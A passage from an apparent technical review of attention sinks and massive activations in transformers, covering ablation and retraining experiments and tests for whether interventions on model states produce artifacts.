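Zhang and colleagues also found a more precise way to remove visual sinks. Seven of their ten models had substantial visual sinks. In those seven, the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key after the researchers subtracted the average image key. This alignment separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in all seven, while the lengths of hidden states, keys and values each failed to do so in at least one.

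They tested whether the alignment causes the attention, using 20 images and the four of these models with full attention in every layer. Removing the component along the text sink's key reduced the sinks' share of image attention to zero, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Copying the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens gave them 91–97% of the image attention, while a random key of the same length gave them at most 9%.

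The removal experiment uses a milder edit. Let $\hat u$ be the direction of the text sink's key and $k_j$ the key of a visual sink. The new key is

$$k_j' = k_j-\big(k_j\cdot\hat u-m\big)\hat u,$$

where $m$ is the median of $k\cdot\hat u$ over all image tokens. The sink keeps its value vector and its place in the softmax, and along this one direction its key becomes typical of the image. This is closer to replacing the sink with something the model normally produces than to deleting it.

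The test used V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. These are the results for the seven models with substantial visual sinks:

| Model | Text sink's share of attention | Largest share of image attention on one token | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 25% → 4% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 24% → 5% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
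| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 34% → 5% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 57% → 2% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | – | 15% → 13% | 68% → 65% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | – | 32% → 30% | 44% → 44% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | – | 41% → 39% | 39% → 36% | 78% |

In the first four models, the freed attention went back to the text sink and the attention on the object in question hardly changed, which is why Zhang and colleagues describe the image sinks' attention as borrowed. The image sinks had also contributed little to the attention output, because their value vectors were short. In the layer where they were strongest, they held 29–77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output's length. Their contribution pointed in the same direction as the text sink's value, so the text sink could replace it.

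Gemma-4 has a different architecture, in which most layers attend only within a sliding window. In a long prompt, the text sink falls outside the question's window, and a few image tokens serve as sinks in those layers instead. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fit inside the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text, and attention on the strongest image token fell by at least two-thirds. Gemma-4's visual sinks have values of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers.

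In Gemma-4, the edit changed the model's output but barely lowered the largest share of image attention, so it didn't remove the sinks. The table therefore doesn't support attributing the lower agreement to the loss of a sink that has no substitute. The effect of removing Gemma-4's sinks is still unknown.

The edit also reduced accuracy in Qwen3-VL-2B, whose sinks are weak, from 68% to 61%, because it altered tokens that were only loosely aligned with the text sink. Restricting the edit to the upper three-quarters of the layers restored the original accuracy. A drop in accuracy after "removing sinks" can therefore come from altering tokens that were mistaken for sinks.

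### Preventing the massive activations

Ngnawé and colleagues intervened earlier in the process, just before the block that writes the massive values. That block responds strongly to one input direction, $t$, which they estimated from its weights. They removed this component from what the block's feed-forward part reads for each image token:

$$x' = x-(t\cdot x)\,t,\qquad \lVert t\rVert=1.$$

The edit leaves the hidden state unchanged and hardly changes the block's output for ordinary image tokens. On unaltered photographs, it eliminated visual massive activations in six of the ten models that form them and made them 45–81% less frequent in the other four.

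In eight of the ten models, 1,599 of 1,600 POPE answers stayed the same. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of open questions about photographs, changed by at most 0.6 points. It didn't change for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the only member of its family with visual massive activations.

However, the unchanged POPE answers are weak evidence about the effect of removing one or two sinks, because a much cruder edit also barely changed them. In one of the paper's own comparisons, setting the feed-forward part's whole input to zero for every image token discarded everything that part would have computed about the picture, yet 99% of POPE answers stayed the same in the median model.

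Captions are more sensitive. The edit left 53% of captions unchanged in Molmo2-8B and only 13% in Pixtral-12B. Removing a random direction left 88% and 63% unchanged, so disturbing the models at all causes part of the change, but most of it is specific to the massive activations. The edit had this effect in Molmo2-8B even though massive activations remained on 45.5% of images.

Yet Pixtral-12B's VQAv2 accuracy rose by 2.6 points, and its CIDEr score, which measures how closely captions match human descriptions, rose by 0.158. The intervention changed nearly everything the model wrote but slightly improved its scores. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no effect in Pixtral, but they tested short multiple-choice answers and changed only the sink's key, leaving its massive values in place. Running both edits on the same captions would show whether the task or the edit explains the different results.

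Changing the input image can also remove visual massive activations, without any edit inside the model. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for tiny changes to the image that would create or remove these activations. Changing each colour value by at most 1 part in 255 removed them on 95–100% of the eligible images in nine models. Across all attempts, including those that used larger changes or tried to create massive activations, yes/no answers stayed the same 93–100% of the time. The model computes the resulting state itself from a nearly identical image, so the objection that an experimenter forced it into an impossible state is weaker here. However, the altered pixels may affect more than the sink.

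### When attention maps are the output

Visual sinks are a bigger problem for people who read attention maps than for the models. Many methods crop the most attended part of an image or discard the least attended tokens, assuming that attention shows which parts of the image the model uses. In the four full-attention models with strong sinks, the most attended image token was never on the object in question before Zhang and colleagues' edit. After the edit, it was on the object in 16–72% of images. The object received no more attention than before, but the sinks no longer outranked it.

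The researchers built a tool that uses the attention map to choose image crops. When a model becomes uncertain during its reasoning, the tool crops the region with the most attention from the original photograph and shows it to the model again. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops chosen from the original map missed the object 78% of the time, while crops from the edited map missed it 10% of the time. Over 28 combinations of model and benchmark, showing the model a crop raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the edited one. The edit applies only to a separate pass that produces the map, so these gains come from better crops, not from the model working better without sinks.

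Kang and colleagues took 60% of the attention that sinks received in selected heads and gave it to the other image tokens, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy from 84.8% to 85.9%. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar redistribution in their newer models. It increased attention on the relevant object by up to 2.6 times but didn't change accuracy, and it disturbed the output more than editing the keys did.

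### Taking attention from the text sinks too

All of these removals leave the text sink in place, so they can't show that a model needs no sinks. Removing a visual sink alone can also affect the ordinary tokens far less than removing both sinks. Suppose a head gives 0.85 of its attention to the text sink, 0.05 to a visual sink and 0.10 to the ordinary tokens. Deleting the visual sink raises the ordinary tokens' share to 0.105. Deleting only the text sink raises it to 0.67 and the visual sink's share to 0.33. Deleting both raises the ordinary tokens' share to 1.

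One of Kang and colleagues' comparisons comes close to a joint test, because their redistribution takes attention from both text and visual sinks. When they applied it in all heads instead of selected ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored 0.0 on all three benchmarks they tried. But the freed attention went to image tokens, so the model may have failed because heads that normally put little attention on image content took in a lot of it. Deleting both kinds of sink and letting the softmax rescale the remaining weights would be a cleaner experiment.

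The text sink and the visual sinks aren't independent either. Ngnawé and colleagues blocked the attention that a future visual sink pays to the text sink, which prevented the visual sink's massive activation on at least 75% of images in nine models and on two of three images in the tenth. The blocked attention went to other image tokens, whose values were 1.9 to 6.5 times as large as the text sink's. Their contributions overwrote the future sink's state before it could trigger the later block. Removing the text sink early enough would therefore often remove the visual sinks too, and an experimenter who deleted both would struggle to tell which loss caused the damage.

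### Sinks in diffusion models

Image generators would offer another test, because they produce a picture instead of a short answer. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. Its sinks could differ between steps, so an experimenter would have to identify them again at each one. Cutting the attention scores that direct weight to a sink redistributes that weight to other tokens, while cutting the sink's value vector leaves the attention weights unchanged and removes only what the sink contributes.

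As with Pixtral-12B's captions, the choice of measure would matter. A picture could change a lot and still match its prompt equally well, so measuring only the match could miss the effect of the sinks.

Diffusion language models generate text similarly, filling in masked words over several steps, and each token can attend to tokens before and after it. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that their sinks move during generation and that masking the sinks reduces performance only slightly. If another token can take over as the sink at the next step, this robustness may have the same cause as LLaVA's. Tracking where the attention goes after each sink is masked would show whether another token takes over.

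## Models trained without sinks

The interventions so far all act on a finished model, whose weights developed with the sink in place. Researchers can instead change the architecture or the training, and check whether a model that never forms sinks turns out equally good. Ablation compares two runs of the same weights $\theta_A$, while retraining compares two sets of weights:

$$\Delta_{\text{retrain}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_B,x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_A,x)\big].$$

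Here $\theta_B$ stands for the weights that training produces under the changed design. The new model runs normally, so no intervention forces it off-distribution, but all its other weights may also differ from the original model's.

### Learned keys and values

Sun, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if a sink is an implicit bias, a model with an explicit one shouldn't need it. They gave every attention head in a GPT-2 model an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which are learned parameters and belong to no token:

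$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v')=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values. Every token can attend to the extra key-value pair, which is the same in every text.

They trained this model alongside a standard GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with a learned sink token at the start of each sequence, using about two billion tokens for each model. All three reached a validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this a perplexity, but it is almost certainly the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Massive activations developed in the standard model and in the one with the sink token, but not in the one with $k'$ and $v'$.

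This model did not need massive activations, probably because $k'$ and $v'$ are separate parameters for each head and do not depend on the residual stream. A sink token passes through the network like any other token, so its hidden state has to produce a distinctive key in every layer. Most of the attention in this model went to $k'$ and $v'$, even in the first layer, so it still had a sink for spare attention.

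Three other designs failed to prevent massive activations. One fixed $k'$ and $v'$ at zero, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Another added a learned coordinate to the queries and keys, and the last added a learned constant $v'$ directly to each head's output.

The zero key probably fails because its score is 0 for every query. To put 90% of its attention on the zero key when there are 1,000 other tokens, a head would have to lower all their scores to about −9. With a learned key, a query can raise the score of $k'$ instead.

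During training, heads seem to need a harmless place to put attention more than they need a constant vector, so the failure of the constant output is less surprising than it would be if a sink mainly supplied a bias. Gu and colleagues tested the key and the value separately in models of about 60 million parameters. Adding a learned key with its value fixed at zero removed both the first-token sink and the massive activations, at comparable performance. Adding a learned value without a key removed neither. When they gave the learned key a fixed value and increased that value's length, massive activations returned, presumably because attending to the key no longer left the output nearly unchanged.

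### Training with a dedicated sink token

The sink token in the GPT-2 comparison comes from Xiao and colleagues, who pretrained three models with 160 million parameters each. One was standard, one used the softmax with an extra 1 in its denominator, and one had a learned sink token at the start of every training sample. The sink token did not slow training or lower benchmark scores. On the easy science questions, for example, accuracy was 45.6% with the token and 45.2% without it.

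They then measured perplexity on a book with a cache of 1,024 tokens, keeping different numbers of tokens from the start:

| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 in the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The three models perform equally well when four tokens are kept. Evicting all four tokens raises the standard model's loss by 0.43 and the learned-sink model's loss by 4.23, about ten times as much. The learned-sink model came to depend on its dedicated token far more than the standard model depends on its first tokens.

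Gu and colleagues' results fit this. A learned sink token acted as a sink in 74.12% of heads, compared with only 18.18% for the first token of their standard model, and the two models' losses were almost identical (3.72 and 3.73). Removing the learned token or biases after training significantly reduced performance.

The damage from ablation therefore does not measure how much a model gains from having a sink available during training. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison the gain was close to zero, while the damage ranged from moderate to catastrophic. (The result for the extra 1 is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the implied zero token counts among the kept ones. If it does, the perplexity of 29,214 comes from taking the extra 1 away.)

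### When sinks fail to form

Gu and colleagues also varied the optimisation, data and architecture of their small models. In the standard setup, sinks appeared between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. Sinks appeared with every method of encoding position that the researchers tried, and also with no position encoding. They appeared whether normalisation came before or after each block.

The training data determined where attention sinks formed. Replacing the first token of every training chunk with a random one increased the share of sink heads to 27.03%. Randomising the first two tokens moved most of the sinks to the second token. When a fixed token was placed second or third, it became the sink. These results suggest that, during training, sinks form at a position that many other tokens can attend to and that carries little useful content.

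Some training settings eliminated sinks by damaging the model. Very strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, cut the share of sink heads to 0.01% but raised the loss from 3.73 to 5.24. Sinks also disappeared in models trained on too little data, but those models overfitted. Models damaged in either way are too weak to show that a capable model can do without sinks.

Changing the softmax itself is more informative. In sigmoid attention without normalisation, each weight depends only on its own score:

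$$o_i=\sum_j \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)v_j,\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When attention weights don't have to sum to one, a head can contribute almost nothing by giving every token a weight near zero. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models with this kind of attention, at sizes up to one billion parameters. This supports the explanation that sinks arise, at least partly, because softmax forces each head's weights to sum to one.

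### Replacing the sink with a gate

A model can also keep the softmax if it has another way to turn a head down. A sink to which token $i$ gives weight $a_i$ already does this through the implicit gate $1-a_i$ described earlier. With $s_{ij}$ for the attention scores and 0 for the sink's position, this gate is

$$1-a_i=\sigma\!\left(\log\sum_{j\neq 0}e^{s_{ij}}-s_{i0}\right).$$

It closes when the sink's score is high compared with the other tokens' combined score.

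Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, made the gate explicit. They multiplied each head's output by a sigmoid of the attending token's normalised state $x_i$:

$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_\theta),$$

where $W_\theta$ is learned and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A simpler version uses one number per head. They compared these gates with other ways of enlarging a language model of 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token. Each version trained on 400 billion tokens:

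| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Half as many query heads again | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more expert blocks | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| One gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| One gate per coordinate | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.82 |

Gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. This is the best evidence that a capable language model doesn't need a strong sink, because the gated model is larger than the other sink-free models described here and performs better than its standard counterpart.

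The improvement cannot all be credited to the missing sinks. The gate also adds a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as a single linear map, and Qiu and colleagues name this as one of the two main reasons for the gain. The gate also stabilises training; a 48-layer standard model diverged at a learning rate at which the gated model trained well. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with total parameters held equal, perplexity improved only from 6.180 to 6.130.

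Sun, Canziani and colleagues used Llama-style models with seven billion parameters to test which kinds of gate work. They kept the threshold of 0.3 but counted a sink at any position in the first half of a 64-token text.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Per head, depends on the current state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Per coordinate, depends on the current state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
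| Per head, learned constant | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token's identity | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only the gates that respond to the current state nearly eliminate sinks. A constant gate can permanently weaken a head, but it can't open it for one token and close it for the next. The researchers conclude that sinks act as input-dependent gates, and that models with explicit gates of this kind no longer need sinks.

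Replacing a sink's state with its mean, as in the replacement experiments, fixes its key and value but not the other tokens' queries, so the gate still responds to the input. A content effect of zero therefore shows that the sink's own state needn't vary, but its effect on the other tokens may still vary.

### Massive activations and sinks come apart

Besides the extra normalisation step mentioned earlier, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with two other changes to the normalisation that links massive activations to sinks:

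| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional step after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Additional step after each block, input step only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The extra step after a block prevents the block from adding an enormous value to the residual stream at once. DynamicTanh squashes each entry separately instead of rescaling the whole vector, so one large entry can't shrink the others towards zero. All three changes reduced the largest activation by at least 86%, yet sinks remained common. With DynamicTanh they became more common, and the first token still served as the sink.

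This result is compatible with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' experiment in LLaMA3-8B, where blocking the massive activations removed every sink head. That model had already learned to form its sinks using massive activations, while the retrained models could learn another method. Massive activations can therefore cause sinks in one trained model without being necessary for sinks in general.

The same study also reduced sinks without reducing the largest activations. When the training loss covered only positions 1,024 to 5,120 of each sequence, the share of sink heads fell to 8.0%, while the largest activation rose to 42,365. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. The researchers infer that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting heads ignore distant text.

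That inference is less secure than the normalisation result. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers always counted sink heads on 64-token texts, but this model was never trained to make predictions that early in a text. Its early tokens may attend differently from its later ones. Counting sinks at the positions the loss covered would show whether they had really disappeared.

The training runs were also short. The stated budget is 100 billion tokens, but the appendix lists 5,000 steps of two million tokens each, which is 10 billion. Training the standard model for twice as long raised its share of sink heads from 46.0% to 63.3%, so models trained for longer might respond differently to these changes. The tables give a single figure for each design, with no spread over repeated runs, so perplexity differences of 0.1 mean little.

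### What retraining can settle

These experiments test whether a capable model needs sinks, and results from the gated models suggest that it doesn't. The best counterargument is that every successful design replaces the sink with a learned key, a gate or attention weights that needn't sum to one, so a head can still do nothing when it isn't needed. On this view, a model can do without a sink token only if something else serves the same function.

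*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims necessity in its title and gives evidence from what it calls trigger-conditional tasks. If sinks are necessary in ordinary softmax attention, that would be compatible with the designs that succeed without them, because sigmoid attention drops the softmax and gated attention adds a gate after it. The failure of constant gates also supports the view that models need some input-dependent way to reduce a head's output.

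Retraining is much weaker evidence about what a sink does in an existing model. The retrained model has developed a substitute, and its other layers have adapted to it. Equal perplexity shows that training can find another solution, but not that the original model already contains one that would work if its sink were deleted. For example, Xiao and colleagues' three models perform equally well until tokens are evicted, after which their perplexities differ by a factor of up to a thousand.

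Comparing retrained models can still reveal the sink's function. If a state-dependent gate makes sinks unnecessary and a constant gate doesn't, gating is probably why training produces sinks. Zeroing the sink at inference can't show this, because it removes every function of the sink at once.

A trained model may also use a sink for something other than the purpose that made it form. Gu and colleagues trained small models with a learned key whose value was zero throughout training, and the models performed normally. But when Fu and colleagues zeroed the first token's value in all heads of Qwen3-8B, the model lost about half of its margin over guessing on MMLU. Evidently, a model can come to rely on a value that it might not have needed if it had been trained without it.

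## Testing whether an intervention's effect is an artifact

Retraining avoids off-distribution states but produces a different model. Zeroing a sink in an existing model may cause damage both by creating an off-distribution state and by removing something the model uses. Most sink studies compare zero ablation with mean ablation to estimate how much each contributes. Researchers who study interventions in general have looked for a more direct test of whether an effect is spurious.

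### Why patched states leave the natural distribution

Activation patching replaces part of a network's state on one input with the corresponding part of its state on another. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that the combined state can be one that no input produces, even though each part comes from a real input.

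Suppose that a network's natural states fill a disc in the plane, with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two natural states, $c+u$ and $c+v$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other:

$$\hat h = c+(u_1,v_2),\qquad \lVert\hat h-c\rVert^2=u_1^2+v_2^2.$$

If $u=(r,0)$ and $v=(0,r)$, both original states lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched state lies $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. Patching can leave any convex region except a box with sides parallel to the axes, because only a box contains every combination of its own coordinate values. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in Llama-type models. In each case, the edited states differed from natural states more than one set of natural states differed from another.

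The proof extends to whole tokens if we treat the vectors of all the tokens as one long state. Parodi and colleagues replaced each photograph's registers with those from another photograph. The network had produced all of these registers itself, but never in combination with the patches they were now paired with. The scores hardly changed, so a state can be off-distribution without doing measurable damage.

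### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural states harmless when it doesn't change the result of later computation. For a weight matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv=0$ is harmless, because $W(h+v)=Wh$. For a longer computation $\psi$, a change $v$ is harmless if $\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)$ for every natural state $x$.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on which computation it affects. Halving a sink's massive activations should be nearly harmless to the next block, because RMSNorm removes almost all of the change, but it could still disrupt the late blocks that cancel those values.

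A pernicious departure activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a small network that reads a state of four numbers and computes the score

$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A positive score means class A. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The third term is zero for all four.

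Now suppose that a researcher adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B state. Both scores become positive, so the edit seems to have found what distinguishes A from B. But the first state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose score of 0.5 comes entirely from the third term, which no natural input activates. (The second state scores 0.25 through the first term, which natural inputs do use, so only one of the two successes depends on the hidden pathway.)

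To confirm this, Grant and colleagues move the first edited state back to the nearest point between the two class A states, and the score falls to zero. But that point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of class A, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so the check is weaker than it looks. The example also shows that an average can be an unnatural state with its own effect. This matters less for a sink whose state barely varies. Register states do vary, but for them the noise and shuffling controls gave nearly the same scores as the averages.

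A departure may also cause damage only in some contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the edited state gives class A when a context value is below 0.75 and an unrelated class C when it is higher, although no natural state gives class C with a context value below 1. A test that covers only context values below 0.75 would miss this. Similarly, in the experiments on visual sinks, an edit to Pixtral-12B barely changed its yes/no answers but changed most of its captions.

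Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. Suppose the claim is only that writing zeros into DINOv3's registers lowers its accuracy. That is true even if the zeros activate a hidden pathway, because the accuracy did fall. But if the claim is that the drop measures how much the network relies on its registers in normal use, a pathway that is inactive on ordinary photographs could account for part of the drop and make the claim false. A researcher may even want to push a state in a direction that supposedly has no effect on the network, to check that it has none. So the paper offers no general method for classifying a departure as harmful.

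### Rules based on distance and effect

Some software nevertheless applies such a classification automatically. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. For each patched component, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from the component's normal activations, which is a distance in standard deviations that takes correlations into account:

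$$D=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

Here $a$ is the patched activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the normal ones. If $D$ exceeds 2, the library checks how much the patch changed the difference in score between a preferred and a rejected answer. It labels the departure pernicious if the change is at least 10% of the original difference, and harmless otherwise.

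This rule is circular. It treats a large effect as the sign that a distant intervention is spurious, so no distant intervention can ever count as having a large and genuine effect. Applied to massive activations, the rule would classify zeroing as pernicious in LLaMA-2-7B, which collapses, and harmless in OPT-6.7B, which is unaffected. Both labels only restate the result of the ablation and don't show whether LLaMA-2-7B needed the constant it lost.

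Nadaf describes the labels only as plausible explanations, but the library uses them to compute a reliability score and flags any run that scores below 0.7. The threshold of 2 also seems far too low. If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution in 4,096 dimensions, as in both models Nadaf tested, a typical normal activation has a $D$ of about 64. With the formula as the paper states it, almost every activation would exceed the threshold, so the label would depend only on the size of the effect.

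Grant and colleagues suggest a more careful procedure for cases where a departure from natural states counts as harmful if it affects later layers and harmless otherwise. To test the unnatural part of an edit separately from the rest, the procedure fits a flat subspace to the natural states nearest the edited one, isolates the part of the edit that lies outside that subspace, and adds this part to natural states to see whether it changes the behaviour.

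The procedure would probably miss a zeroed massive activation, however. In LLaMA2-7B, nearly all the variation among sink states lies in the two massive coordinates. A flat subspace fitted to these states extends along those coordinates without limit, including down to zero. Hardly any of the edit would fall outside the subspace, so the zeroed state would look natural by this measure, even though zero is far outside the massive values' usual range. The zeroed state might also look natural compared with the states of ordinary tokens, which have no massive values, so whether a state counts as off-distribution depends partly on which states the researcher compares it with.

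### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions worked for the wrong reason, so there are no known cases on which to test a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on 928 configurations of models, tasks and pathways.

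Each configuration has 24 planted units that read the state at a layer after the intervention. A unit with input direction $u$ computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x-b),$$

where the threshold $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on every prompt and leaves the model's answers unchanged. If an intervention pushes the state past the threshold, the unit becomes active and can alter the answer.

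The two main tasks were choosing a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about someone such as a king. Liu and Chen edited the state at the subject noun or at the last token, using another prompt's state, a scaled difference between class averages or a learned direction. They counted an intervention as successful if it produced the other answer. They then ran it again with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had originally worked through the wrong mechanism.

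In three versions of the benchmark, the pathway pushes at least some units outside their normal range. In the fourth, it acts through 128 existing units and keeps each within its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

The paper scores detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector gives the genuine success the higher score more often than not.

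| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Projection and clamping, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
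| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

### Distance points the wrong way

On the gender task, the nearest-neighbour distance has an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes usually lie closer to natural states than genuine ones. Reversing the score would help in Qwen2.5-7B but not on the verb task in Pythia-6.9B, and a researcher with an ordinary model would not know whether to reverse it. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push through a planted pathway is enough to change the answer, while a genuine change often needs a larger push.

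This result depends partly on how the researchers built the pathways. The thresholds lie only 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations above the highest natural value, so the pathways are easy to trigger. If the pathways required larger departures from natural values, distance might identify them better. Distance also did somewhat better when the researchers included failed interventions and asked whether the pathways supplied most of the decision, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.84. Distance may therefore still matter for a change as extreme as zeroing a massive activation. But the benchmark does show that a replacement close to a natural state can work through the wrong mechanism, so closeness alone doesn't make a replacement trustworthy.

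### Clamping the later units

Liu and Chen propose testing the later layers instead. They record each later feed-forward unit's activity at the last token on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, and take the range between the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles. They then repeat the intervention with every unit clamped to its range, working layer by layer. Let $D$ now stand for the difference between the two answers' scores after the intervention, and $D_{\text{clamp}}$ for the same difference with the clamps on. The test measures

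$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{clamp}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\,|D(x)|},$$

the part of the decision that disappears, as a fraction of a typical natural margin. HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution.

Clamping had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway was visible in single units. Liu and Chen treat this as a sanity check, because for some of these pathways clamping a unit to its normal range is almost the same as switching the pathway off. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the in-range pathways, a harder test, in the three larger models. Projecting the activity onto nearby natural patterns before clamping raised most of these scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but the score for gender in Qwen2.5-7B was still no better than guessing.

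A simpler detector measures how unusual the later activity is without testing whether it affects the answer. Its AUROC for the visible pathways was 0.57 to 0.94, lower than clamping's in every case. Parodi and colleagues provided this weaker kind of evidence when they measured changes in attention after zeroing registers. The changes show that later layers behaved differently, but not that this caused the loss of accuracy.

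Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on models without planted pathways. For the standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended on out-of-range activity by more than a typical margin. This low rate is evidence only against pathways that are visible in single units, because in the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes that were visible in this way but at most 2.6% of those whose activity stayed in range. Results from a single configuration can also be unstable. Running one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor changed the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

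Interventions found by optimisation seem especially prone to the problem. When the researchers trained a direction to change the answer on the gender task, planted pathways of the visible kind accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of its successes. In GPT-2, penalising unusual later activity during this training cut the share to under 5%. Setting a sink to zero or to its mean involves no optimisation, but optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage. It could in principle find one that compensates for the lost activation through a route the model doesn't normally use.

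### Applying the test to a zeroed sink

Liu and Chen run only patching experiments, none of which writes zeros into a state or targets a sink. The artifact they test for is a right answer produced by the wrong cause, whereas the suspected artifact in a sink ablation is excessive damage. Their method could still be adapted to sink ablations.

A researcher would first run the intact model on ordinary texts and record the range of every later unit at all tokens except the sink. The next step would be to zero the sink, clamp those units to their ranges, and calculate how much of the damage goes away:

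$$R=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{zero, clamped}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{intact}}},$$

where $L$ is the average loss. If $R$ is close to 1, nearly all the damage passes through units outside their normal range. If it is close to 0, the damage occurs even with every unit in its range. Clamping the intact model should leave its loss almost unchanged, which would need checking. The sink's own position has to stay unclamped, because the late blocks there would otherwise be held to their usual outputs and subtract massive values that no longer exist.

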